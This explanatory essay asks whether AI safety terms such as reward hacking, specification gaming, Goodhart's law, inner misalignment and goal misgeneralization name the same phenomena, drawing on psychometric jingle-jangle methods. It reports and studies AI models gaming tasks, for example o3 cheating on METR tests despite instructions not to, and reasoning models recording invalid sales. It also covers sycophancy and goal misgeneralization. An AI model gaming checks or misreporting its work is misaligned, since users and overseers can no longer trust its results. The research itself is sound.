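# Different names for the same problem in AI safety: reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and the safety–ethics divide

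## What a jangle fallacy is and how to test for one

A jangle fallacy is the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. The jingle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that things are the same because they share a name. Both terms come from psychological measurement, where researchers have argued for about a century over whether tests with different names measure different traits.

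AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, is a young field with many terms, and three groups of them may be examples of the jangle fallacy. Goodhart's law, specification gaming and reward hacking all concern measures that someone or something raises without achieving what the measure stood for. Mesa-optimization, inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization all concern the goals that an AI system picks up in training, and how these can differ from the ones its developers intended. AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI are names for whole areas of work. The AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, has already raised this suspicion, using the phrase "jingle jangle fallacies" from psychology.

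### Origins in psychological measurement

In 1904 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike warned against the "unthinking acceptance of verbal equality as proof of real equality". Lawson and Robins (2021), in *Sibling Constructs*, trace the jingle fallacy to that line. In a recent example, the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test and the Nelson-Denny Reading Test each include a widely used test called "reading comprehension". If the two measured the same skill, people who did well on one would do well on the other, and the correlation between the scores would be close to 1. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports correlations of 0.21 and 0.15 from two earlier investigations. The readers were all average or better, which by itself lowers a correlation, but these figures are still very low for two tests of supposedly the same skill.

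Truman Kelley, an American specialist in educational statistics, named the reverse error, the jangle fallacy, in 1927. Kelley objected to treating two expressions as really different when they were "covering in fact the same basic situation", such as "intelligence" and "achievement". Schools gave one kind of test to find out how able a pupil was and another to find out how much the pupil had learned. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018) report in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* that Kelley put the overlap between the two at about 90%, and that a later analysis by Coleman and Cureton put it at about 95%. They argue that people still make the same mistake about the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests, which the test companies market as measures of academic achievement. In one sample of 917 people, SAT scores correlated at 0.82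 with a measure of general intelligence taken from a different set of tests, which means the two share about two thirds of their variation (0.82 squared). Intelligence and achievement therefore seem to be largely, but not exactly, the same thing.

Either mistake can waste years of work. In *Fifty psychological and psychiatric terms to avoid*, Lilienfeld, Sauvigné and colleagues (2015) recall that dozens of studies in the 1960s investigated a personality dimension called "repression-sensitization". Later research found it to be essentially the same as trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious. A jingle can do more direct damage, because findings about one thing are attributed to another. Lawson and Robins recount that a 1996 article by Roy Baumeister and co-authors treated self-esteem and narcissism as interchangeable and concluded, largely from research on narcissism, that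 high self-esteem is associated with violence and that promoting it might be dangerous. In *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) conclude that neither systematic reviews nor meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, currently catch such errors.

The fallacy is to conclude that two things exist because there are two names. A cook can write "aubergine" in one recipe and "eggplant" in another without error, but a shopper who reads both and looks for two vegetables has made the mistake. Even if the shopper knows a lot about aubergines and nothing about eggplants, that reflects only what the shopper has read and is not evidence of two vegetables. Similarly, two research terms can have separate literatures, founding papers and groups of specialists and still name one phenomenon.

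### How psychologists look for overlap

The simplest check is to give two questionnaires to the same people and correlate the scores. Grit, defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, correlates at 0.77 with conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality. Angela Duckworth and the other psychologists who introduced grit argued that it differs in putting more weight on long-term stamina and on sticking with the same interests. Critics replied that conscientiousness already includes persistence toward long-term goals. The correlation cannot settle this dispute, because different things can also correlate strongly, as height and shoe size do.

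Factor analysis estimates how many hidden quantities are needed to explain a pattern of scores. The researcher fits one statistical model in which a single factor lies behind all the measures and another with two factors, then checks whether the second factor improves the fit enough to justify including it. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* applies this to six tasks that are all labeled "attention control", three of them long established and three newer. Splitting the tasks into two factors improved the fit by 15.18 on the chi-square scale, where 3.84 is enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. When the participants took the tests again, the improvement was 40.35. The two factors still correlated with each other, so the single label covers two partly overlapping abilities.

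Psychologists also compare how two measures relate to other variables. They call this pattern of relations a construct's nomological network, where a construct is a trait or process that a psychologist infers and cannot observe directly. If two names stand for one thing, both scales should correlate with income, health or aggression to about the same degree, and knowing someone's score on one scale should add nothing to predictions from the other. Lawson and Robins include these checks in a list of ten criteria, along with whether the definitions are similar, whether the constructs share underlying causes and whether one causes the other. Many pairs are what they call "sibling constructs", closely related but not identical, so they do not expect a yes-or-no answer.

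Researchers have not agreed on how closely two nomological networks must match for the concepts to count as the same. Lawson and Robins suggested a cutoff of 0.60, while earlier studies of jangle fallacies had required about 0.90, as Blötner (2025) points out in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*. Blötner thinks the choice should depend on which error would do more harm in the field. Wrongly merging two concepts discards a useful distinction and the work behind it, while keeping two names for one concept leads to parallel lines of research.

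All of these methods require people to take tests, which is slow and expensive, and one count of an American Psychological Association database found more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures. Some researchers therefore compare the wording of the tests instead. Larsen and Bong did this in 2016 with older text-analysis software. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, used a language model to convert 4,452 questionnaire items into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a text a position in an abstract space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each of 459 personality scales, Wulff and Mata averaged the embeddings of the items to get a position for the scale's content, and computed a separate position for its name. They counted a pair of scales as a jangle candidate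 if the names were far apart (a similarity below 0.25, where 1 is the maximum) but the contents were close (above 0.64). A pair was a jingle candidate if the names were close (above 0.50) but the contents were far apart (below 0.37).

This turned up 164 jangle candidates and 340 jingle candidates. In one of the jangle pairs, a scale called "conscientiousness" and a scale called "organization" shared seven items. Wulff and Mata describe their cutoffs as arbitrary but principled, and the counts change with the cutoffs, so the totals are not very informative on their own. They also tried to fix the vocabulary by sorting the scales into new groups and relabelling them. The total number of fallacies fell, but broad labels put unlike scales under one name, and narrow labels gave different names to scales that were nearly alike. The relabelling with the fewest fallacies still left 136 jingle and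 18 jangle candidates.

Similar wording is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, treats it as a way to generate hypotheses about which constructs are the same, not to test them. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give an example of how it could mislead. How stressed a person feels and how much of the hormone cortisol their body releases under stress are close in meaning, but there may be good theoretical reasons to treat them as separate constructs.

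### Four questions for terms without scales

Most of this does not apply to AI safety, where researchers mostly define their terms in prose, occasionally in mathematics, and explain them with examples. There is no agreed scale for scoring AI systems on inner misalignment, so researchers cannot check whether those scores correlate with scores for goal misgeneralization. Many of the terms also do not name traits. Goodhart's law is a general observation, reward hacking is something a system does, and responsible AI is an area of work.

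Researchers have compared terms without scales before. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Güss and Powell (2026) examined the many pairs of names that writers have given to two kinds of thinking, one fast and effortless and the other slow and deliberate. The best-known pair is "System 1" and "System 2". Güss and Powell compared the definitions, ran a thought experiment and used a language model to measure how similar the definitions were. They concluded that the different pairs describe essentially the same thing.

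This is convincing for some of the pairs, but the method can go too far. Their list begins with Immanuel Kant's distinction between knowledge that comes from experience and knowledge that is independent of it. They match the first with System 1 and the second with System 2, the slow system. But an adult knows almost instantly that seven and five make twelve, which Kant counts as knowledge independent of experience. One such case outweighs any amount of similar wording when judging whether two terms mean the same thing.

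The test for AI safety terms therefore looks for cases. It is a home-made device, without the validation that a psychological scale would need, and it consists of four questions about any pair of terms:

1. Do the definitions cover the same cases?
2. Is there a case that falls under one term only?
3. Is the cause the same?
4. Would the same remedy work?

Lawson and Robins's list includes comparing definitions and asking about shared causes. It has no question about remedies, only a loosely related check on whether an experimenter can change one construct without changing the other. The question about remedies matters more in AI safety, where people usually name a problem because they hope to fix it.

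Two terms can be compared by the sets of cases they cover, A and B. The terms name the same thing if A = B. One lies inside the other if every case in A is also in B but not the reverse, as with poodles and dogs. They overlap partially if they share some cases but each also has its own, as with doctors and parents. They are distinct if they share no cases. Treating the terms as names for two different things is strictly a jangle fallacy only when A = B, but doing so when the overlap is very large leads to much of the same duplicated work.

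We choose among these four verdicts by comparing the cases each name covers, then look at causes and remedies to judge how much the verdict matters. "The car won't start" describes both a flat battery and an empty tank. That is enough for a driver who only wants to call a taxi, but a mechanic needs separate names because the repairs differ. AI failures that look alike from outside may also have different causes, and using one name for them could then lead people to try the wrong fix.

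Two complications come up often. First, some pairs mix a regularity with an event, as "gravity" and "a fall" do, and one should then compare the event with instances of the regularity. Second, writers define the same term in different ways. Any conclusion then applies only to a particular pair of definitions, so one has to separate the term's senses before comparing either with another term. This step is easy to skip. Hartman observes that work on organizational psychology has concentrated on jangle fallacies and neglected jingle fallacies, partly because the standard statistical tools detect redundancy more easily.

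### The machine-learning vocabulary

Applying the four questions to AI requires a few terms from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate all of these terms.

Suppose a company wants a robot that keeps floors clean. Clean floors are the true objective, which is what the designer or user really wants. Cleanliness is hard for a machine to measure, so the engineers instead give the robot one point for every gram of dust it sucks up, which a sensor can measure. The rule for awarding points is the reward function. The amount of dust collected is a proxy, a measure that the engineers use in place of the true objective and expect to track it.

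The robot also needs a way to choose what to do next, such as turning left, speeding up or returning to the charger, based on what its sensors detect. Researchers call this mapping the policy. It may be close to random at first. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things, the reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour that scored well more likely, without anyone telling the robot how to clean a corner. Developers use the same method on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their policy determines which words come next, and the reward might come from human ratings or from an automatic check of whether computer code works.

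Training is the period when the algorithm adjusts the policy, and deployment is the period when customers use the result. Suppose the company trains its robot in a test flat with bare floors, where dust always gathers along the walls. A customer's home has rugs, a cat, and crumbs in the middle of the kitchen. This difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix in deployment is called a distribution shift. A robot that learned to follow walls will still follow them competently in the new home but leave the crumbs, even though picking them up would earn it points under the original reward function.

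A different problem can arise while the robot is still in the test flat. The robot might bump into a potted plant, spill the soil and vacuum it up. That earns more points than an hour of ordinary cleaning, so the algorithm makes bumping into plants more likely. The recorded amount of dust collected rises from week to week, but the floor is no cleaner than before.

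## Goodhart's law, specification gaming and reward hacking

The vacuum cleaner that spills soil and then collects it fits all three terms. Its dust count stopped indicating how clean the floors were once training pushed the count up, as Goodhart's law predicts. It satisfied the literal reward function without cleaning anything, which is specification gaming. It earned points in a way the company never wanted, which is reward hacking. Whether the terms are synonyms depends on whose definitions one uses.

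### Where the terms come from

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes:

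- Regressional: the measure and the goal correlate only imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: selection goes beyond the range where the correlation held. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but some of the tallest people in the world have a growth disorder and can hardly run.
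- Causal: raising the measure does nothing for the goal, because the measure never caused it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine a chatbot whose informative answers are both longer and better. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure, like a player who puts lifts in his shoes before the club measures him.

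Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term in their title, *Specification gaming*, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples from AI. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The definition also covers human behaviour, and their first everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework. Specification gaming can occur even when the reward is well written, because they count the simulator as part of the specification. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

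These behaviours count as gaming only because the designer intended something else. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it win. They know of no objective way to tell a bad surprise from a good one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) identified reward hacking as a safety problem. The best-known example dates from the same year, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts. Krakovna and colleagues use the same example to illustrate specification gaming.

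Later writers have nested the terms in opposite ways. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat "Goodharting" as one kind of reward gaming, in which training on the proxy first improves the true reward and then, past some point, reduces it. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, call an example of reward hacking an instance of Goodhart's law. In the example, agents that learned the dungeon game NetHack from its score stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the goal of the game. It appears in their chapter on reward hacking, which opens by equating the term with specification gaming.

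*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates reward hacking with a graph in which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward rises and then drops. Karwowski and colleagues, including Skalse, draw much the same curve and label it Goodharting. The NeurIPS conference website lists the 2022 paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) puts all three terms under one heading, as research on agents that optimize a proxy in place of the quality it should match.

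Reward tampering means that an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the computer memory that stores the score. The vacuum cleaner would be tampering if it shook its dust sensor until the sensor registered dust that was not there. Skalse and colleagues class tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and Krakovna and colleagues list it among the challenges in solving specification gaming, so both groups place it within the larger category. Some earlier researchers had distinguished tampering from reward gaming, but Skalse and colleagues find that distinction imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering like any other behaviour.

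### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition in this area. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) for what it can expect under the true reward function. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

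Their example is another cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy might reward only the attic, [1, 0, 0], or only the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0].

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
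| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because a robot can raise its proxy reward from 0 to 1 by switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone, which lowers its true reward from 2 to 1. The proxy [1, 1, 0] also gives one room no value, but it is unhackable because no choice of rooms has both a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than another choice.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 1. A policy that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails has an expected score of 0.5 on both. The second policy does better on the proxy but worse on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in finite environments where the robot can choose among all stochastic policies (those that may pick actions at random), a proxy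 is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. When the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, by contrast, there are always some imperfect proxies that are unhackable and still rank some policies above others.

The theorem covers almost any proxy that an engineer would write, but calling a proxy hackable is a weak claim. It means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never find that change. The definition even counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

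Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen when a proxy is optimized, so testing it requires evidence of how often the effect occurs. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent walks across. They paired true rewards with proxies that resembled them more or less closely, then increased the optimization step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, and it is not an estimate of the rate in real AI systems, but it does suggest that optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always produce this rise and fall.

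### Cases that only one term covers

A noisy measure gives Goodhart's law without any gaming. Suppose a company hires on an interview score that equals an applicant's real ability plus random error. Ability and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, half of it from ability and half from luck, so the expected ability of an applicant is half the score:

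E[ability | score] = score × 1/(1 + 1).

An applicant who scores 2 has an expected ability of 1, so the company will usually be disappointed in its top scorers, even though nobody cheated or found a loophole. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* calls it seemingly the easiest to beat, because the company can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. Halving every score does not change the ranking, so the company should still hire the top scorer but expect less. Discounting the score would not have helped with the Lego arm, whose designers had to change what they rewarded.

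A higher interview score still predicts higher ability, so a strict reader might object that nothing has collapsed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. The interview is milder than even the weak law by this standard.

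A policy can also be bad from the start. If knocking over plants is the first thing the vacuum cleaner learns, the floor only gets dirtier. This is specification gaming and reward hacking, but it is not Goodharting in Karwowski and colleagues' sense, because the true reward never rose. They devised a way of stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward, but it would not help here because there is no earlier improvement to preserve.

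Whether specification gaming is a kind of Goodhart's law or the reverse therefore depends on how Goodhart's law is defined. If it includes all four variants, gaming is a subset of it, and the noisy interview is an example of Goodhart's law without gaming. Goodharting is instead a subset of gaming if it requires a rise and a fall, since the plant-smashing robot then counts only as gaming. Specification gaming and reward hacking are harder to separate. A student who copies homework is gaming a specification without any reinforcement learning, so the older definitions make reward hacking the narrower term. Within reinforcement learning, the two terms cover the same cases, which have the same cause and need the same fix, so treating them as separate phenomena there would be a jangle fallacy.

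### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people also use the term for two different things. The first, misspecified-reward exploitation, occurs when training reinforces behaviour that scores highly under the reward function but that the developers did not want. The second, task gaming, occurs when a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. One can recognize task gaming by watching the model, but recognizing misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing how the developers trained it.

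Each can occur without the other. If human raters like flattery more than the developers intended, training on their ratings produces a sycophantic chatbot, but the chatbot has not cheated on any task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Joseph Rogero, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports an odder example from OpenAI. A reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, scored text higher if it mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several AI models began mentioning them excessively.

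Task gaming can also arise without a faulty reward. According to the LessWrong post, researchers have produced it while using perfect labels for which outcomes were correct, and by training models on documents about reward hacking. A more speculative possibility is that a sound reward teaches a model never to give up, which could lead it to cheat when a task is too hard. This would resemble goal misgeneralization, in which a model trained with a correct reward still learns the wrong goal. If a faulty reward is not the cause, fixing rewards will not be enough, and the post suggests also making models more willing to admit failure.

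In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes complained in *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that people were using "reward hacking" too loosely. They were saying that o3, an OpenAI model, "reward hacked" when it lied or cheated while working for customers. Byrnes pointed out that a model in deployment receives no reward, so there is nothing to hack. He said the cheating might come from reward hacking in training, or from a cheat-proof training process that made the model ruthless about results. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had attributed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking in training. Byrnes then became more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training had caused o3's behaviour, but still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 had "reward-hacked" a programming problem.

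Rauno Arike, another participant, proposed reserving "reward hacking" for training and letting "specification gaming" also cover prompts. Byrnes responded with the example of a customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat", after which the model deletes the tests that the code should pass. The model has disobeyed its specification, so it can hardly have satisfied it to the letter. Arike agreed that some of these cases are plain failures to follow instructions. A commenter named Kei defended the broad usage, arguing that a specification can be a reward function, an evaluation or a prompt, and that a word for the behaviour is useful wherever it occurs.

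Byrnes's customer example closely resembles a real case. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes tests in which models, especially o3, raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring or the task setup. METR added instructions to one task, including requests not to cheat, but these made almost no difference. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the increase could be chance. This was disobedience if the specification is the prompt, and specification gaming if it is the scoring code. Either way it was task gaming, so that is the more useful label when nobody knows what happened in training.

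METR calls the behaviour reward hacking. A footnote explains that METR follows the common convention of using the term for any cheating on tasks, although the model gets no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the habit over. It also counted some models' attempts to find answers to a set of problems where none were available, partly because training might have instilled this behaviour. In the comments on LessWrong, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*'s author replies that METR's results do not establish the cause, since well-specified training could also have produced the cheating.

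The post acknowledges that the two often coincide, as in experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI where the training reward reinforced cheating on tasks. They would be almost the same in a model that pursued reward for its own sake, because getting a high reward would then be the task it was cheating on. In practice, NIST, the US standards agency, separates the terms, using "reward hacking" for unintended solutions in training and writing that models "cheat on evaluations".

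### Does training on rewards lead to cheating on tasks?

If the two senses share a cause, models should cheat more after reinforcement learning, even on tasks that give them no reward. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested this in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly on some evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings, three of which involved coding. In one, a customer-service bot could offer its feedback link mainly to friendly customers. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

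They compared four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, the developers had produced the second model by giving the first reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at working through problems step by step. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170% (2.7 times the original rate). The 32% increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The smallest increase among the other three pairs was 56%. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

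This is good evidence that reasoning training contributes to task gaming. The pattern fits METR's explanation, since all these models were trained partly on mathematics and coding problems, and the largest increase was in coding. But it does not show that the models had exploited faulty rewards during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training reinforced and how much from the general style of reasoning it produces. Part of the increase may also reflect greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to be able to cheat. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice on the same problems, once with rewards it could exploit and once with rewards it could not, and compare how often each version cheats on new tasks.

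Their experiments with prompts were more encouraging than METR's. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit available in a setting reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a low rate. In the sales setting, the rate fell to nearly zero. But users can't write such an instruction unless they know how the model might cheat. The instructions also don't change training, so they would not correct a reward model that favours flattery or goblins.

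## Mesa-optimization, inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization

A better reward function would not have helped the vacuum cleaner that followed walls and missed the crumbs. In the test flat, the robot collected the dust by following the walls, so training did not favour one over the other. Researchers have called this kind of failure inner misalignment, objective robustness failure, malign generalization and goal misgeneralization. Much of the dispute over these names is about whether they should describe a model's behaviour or its internal workings.

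### Optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A chess program that compares thousands of lines of play is an optimizer by this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

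Training a neural network is a search for settings that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm that runs this search the base optimizer, and the objective it optimizes the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is usually the expected total reward. The trained network might also run a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and they call the objective of its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training, not one that programmers wrote.

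Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants do so through fixed responses, but people can plan, and a person who plans a life without children has a goal other than passing on their genes.

The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intended, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. In this narrow sense, only a mesa-optimizer can be inner misaligned.

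Their example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0.

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, a mesa-optimizer that learned O_alt will navigate to the red objects as competently as it found doors in training. Hubinger and colleagues call such a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere.

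*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) turns this kind of example into a short proof. Suppose that two objectives, O_base and O_alt, make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation, but that in some new situation, every policy optimal for O_alt is very bad for O_base. An agent that is highly competent at O_alt everywhere then behaves in training in a way that is also optimal for O_base. If the training process may return any competent agent with optimal training behaviour, it may return this one, which fails in the new situation. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. That depends on the inductive biases of the training process, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to find when several fit the data.

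### The objection that "mesa-optimizer" is too narrow

Matthew Barnett objected in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that the definition excludes people, who are supposed to be the model case of mesa-optimizers, because they do most things without comparing options against an explicit objective.

Barnett also described a small neural network that plays a maze game in which it needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. The network might learn simply to go to the nearest key, because that is a good rule of thumb. This would be an inner alignment failure in spirit, even though the network does no search. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", for cases where a system behaves so badly in deployment that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

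One of Hubinger's co-authors largely agreed and separated two claims. The claim that AI agents are well described as optimizers was one the co-author was happy to drop. The claim worth keeping was that an agent's goals generally differ from the reward that selected it, whatever the right description of the agent turns out to be. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, distinguished three levels:

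1. The system generalizes in some arbitrary bad way.
2. It generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective.
3. It contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes.

Shah wanted people to worry about level 2, but thought most readers of the 2019 paper worried about level 3. The co-author admitted that they usually used "mesa-optimiser" to mean level 2, "though strictly that's sinful".

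Hubinger wrote in 2020 that the paper should probably have reserved "inner alignment" for the general problem and used another name, such as "mesa-alignment", for the specific one. But when he clarified the terms later that year, he tied "inner alignment" to mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the wider problem, while Shah went on using "inner alignment" broadly. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco named these two usages the objective-focused approach, which concerns the objective a model has inside it, and the generalization-focused approach, which concerns how the model behaves when conditions change.

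In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, John Wentworth draws the line in yet another place. He argues that if training has successfully optimized the base objective, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure. On this view, birth control is an outer failure of evolution because it was missing from the environment where people evolved, whereas masturbation is an inner failure because it was available there and selection had not removed it.

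Two researchers can agree that a model is "inner misaligned" and mean different things by it, an example of the jingle fallacy. The wall-following vacuum cleaner is inner misaligned under Shah's definition. Under Hubinger's, that depends on whether the robot runs an internal search, and under Wentworth's, it is an outer failure if training went as well as it could.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

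The key-seeking network was a thought experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on simple video games, usually with 100,000 randomly generated levels, and then changed one feature of each game.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
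|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
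| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

CoinRun is the clearest case. The agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. In the test, the agent could still dodge enemies and obstacles, but it used these skills to reach the wrong place. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

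To find out what the agent had learned to pursue, they also let it walk through the wall at the end of the level. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so its goal seems to have been to move right, not to reach the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The two parts had learned different proxies, which makes it harder to attribute a single objective to the whole system.

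The yellow gem is a less convincing example. The agent chose it in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. But every target in training had been both yellow and a line, so training didn't determine which feature mattered. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines.

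In keys and chests, which is based on an idea from Barnett, only half of the keys in the test were useful, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent must earn a low reward in the new environment, and on average its path τ must satisfy

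p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if an agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if a device is following fixed responses, averaged over many possible devices. In a small grid, they constructed one set of paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location and another that mostly wandered at random. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent produced the efficient paths and 0.0674 that one produced the wandering paths. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games they relied on plausible guesses about the goals.

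They did not look for search inside their agents, and they say that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* recommends the paper as "previous empirical work demonstrating mesa-optimization". A reader who believed the comment would think that researchers had already found explicit objectives inside trained networks.

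An earlier version of the paper used the name "objective robustness failure". Langosco and colleagues changed it to "goal misgeneralization", a term Shah had proposed, partly to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon.

### A definition that requires no inner search

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a model misgeneralizes when it is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal. "Capable" means that a little tuning or a better prompt would make it do the task well. The model does not need to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one.

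One of their examples involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering, as though its goal was to ask at least one question.

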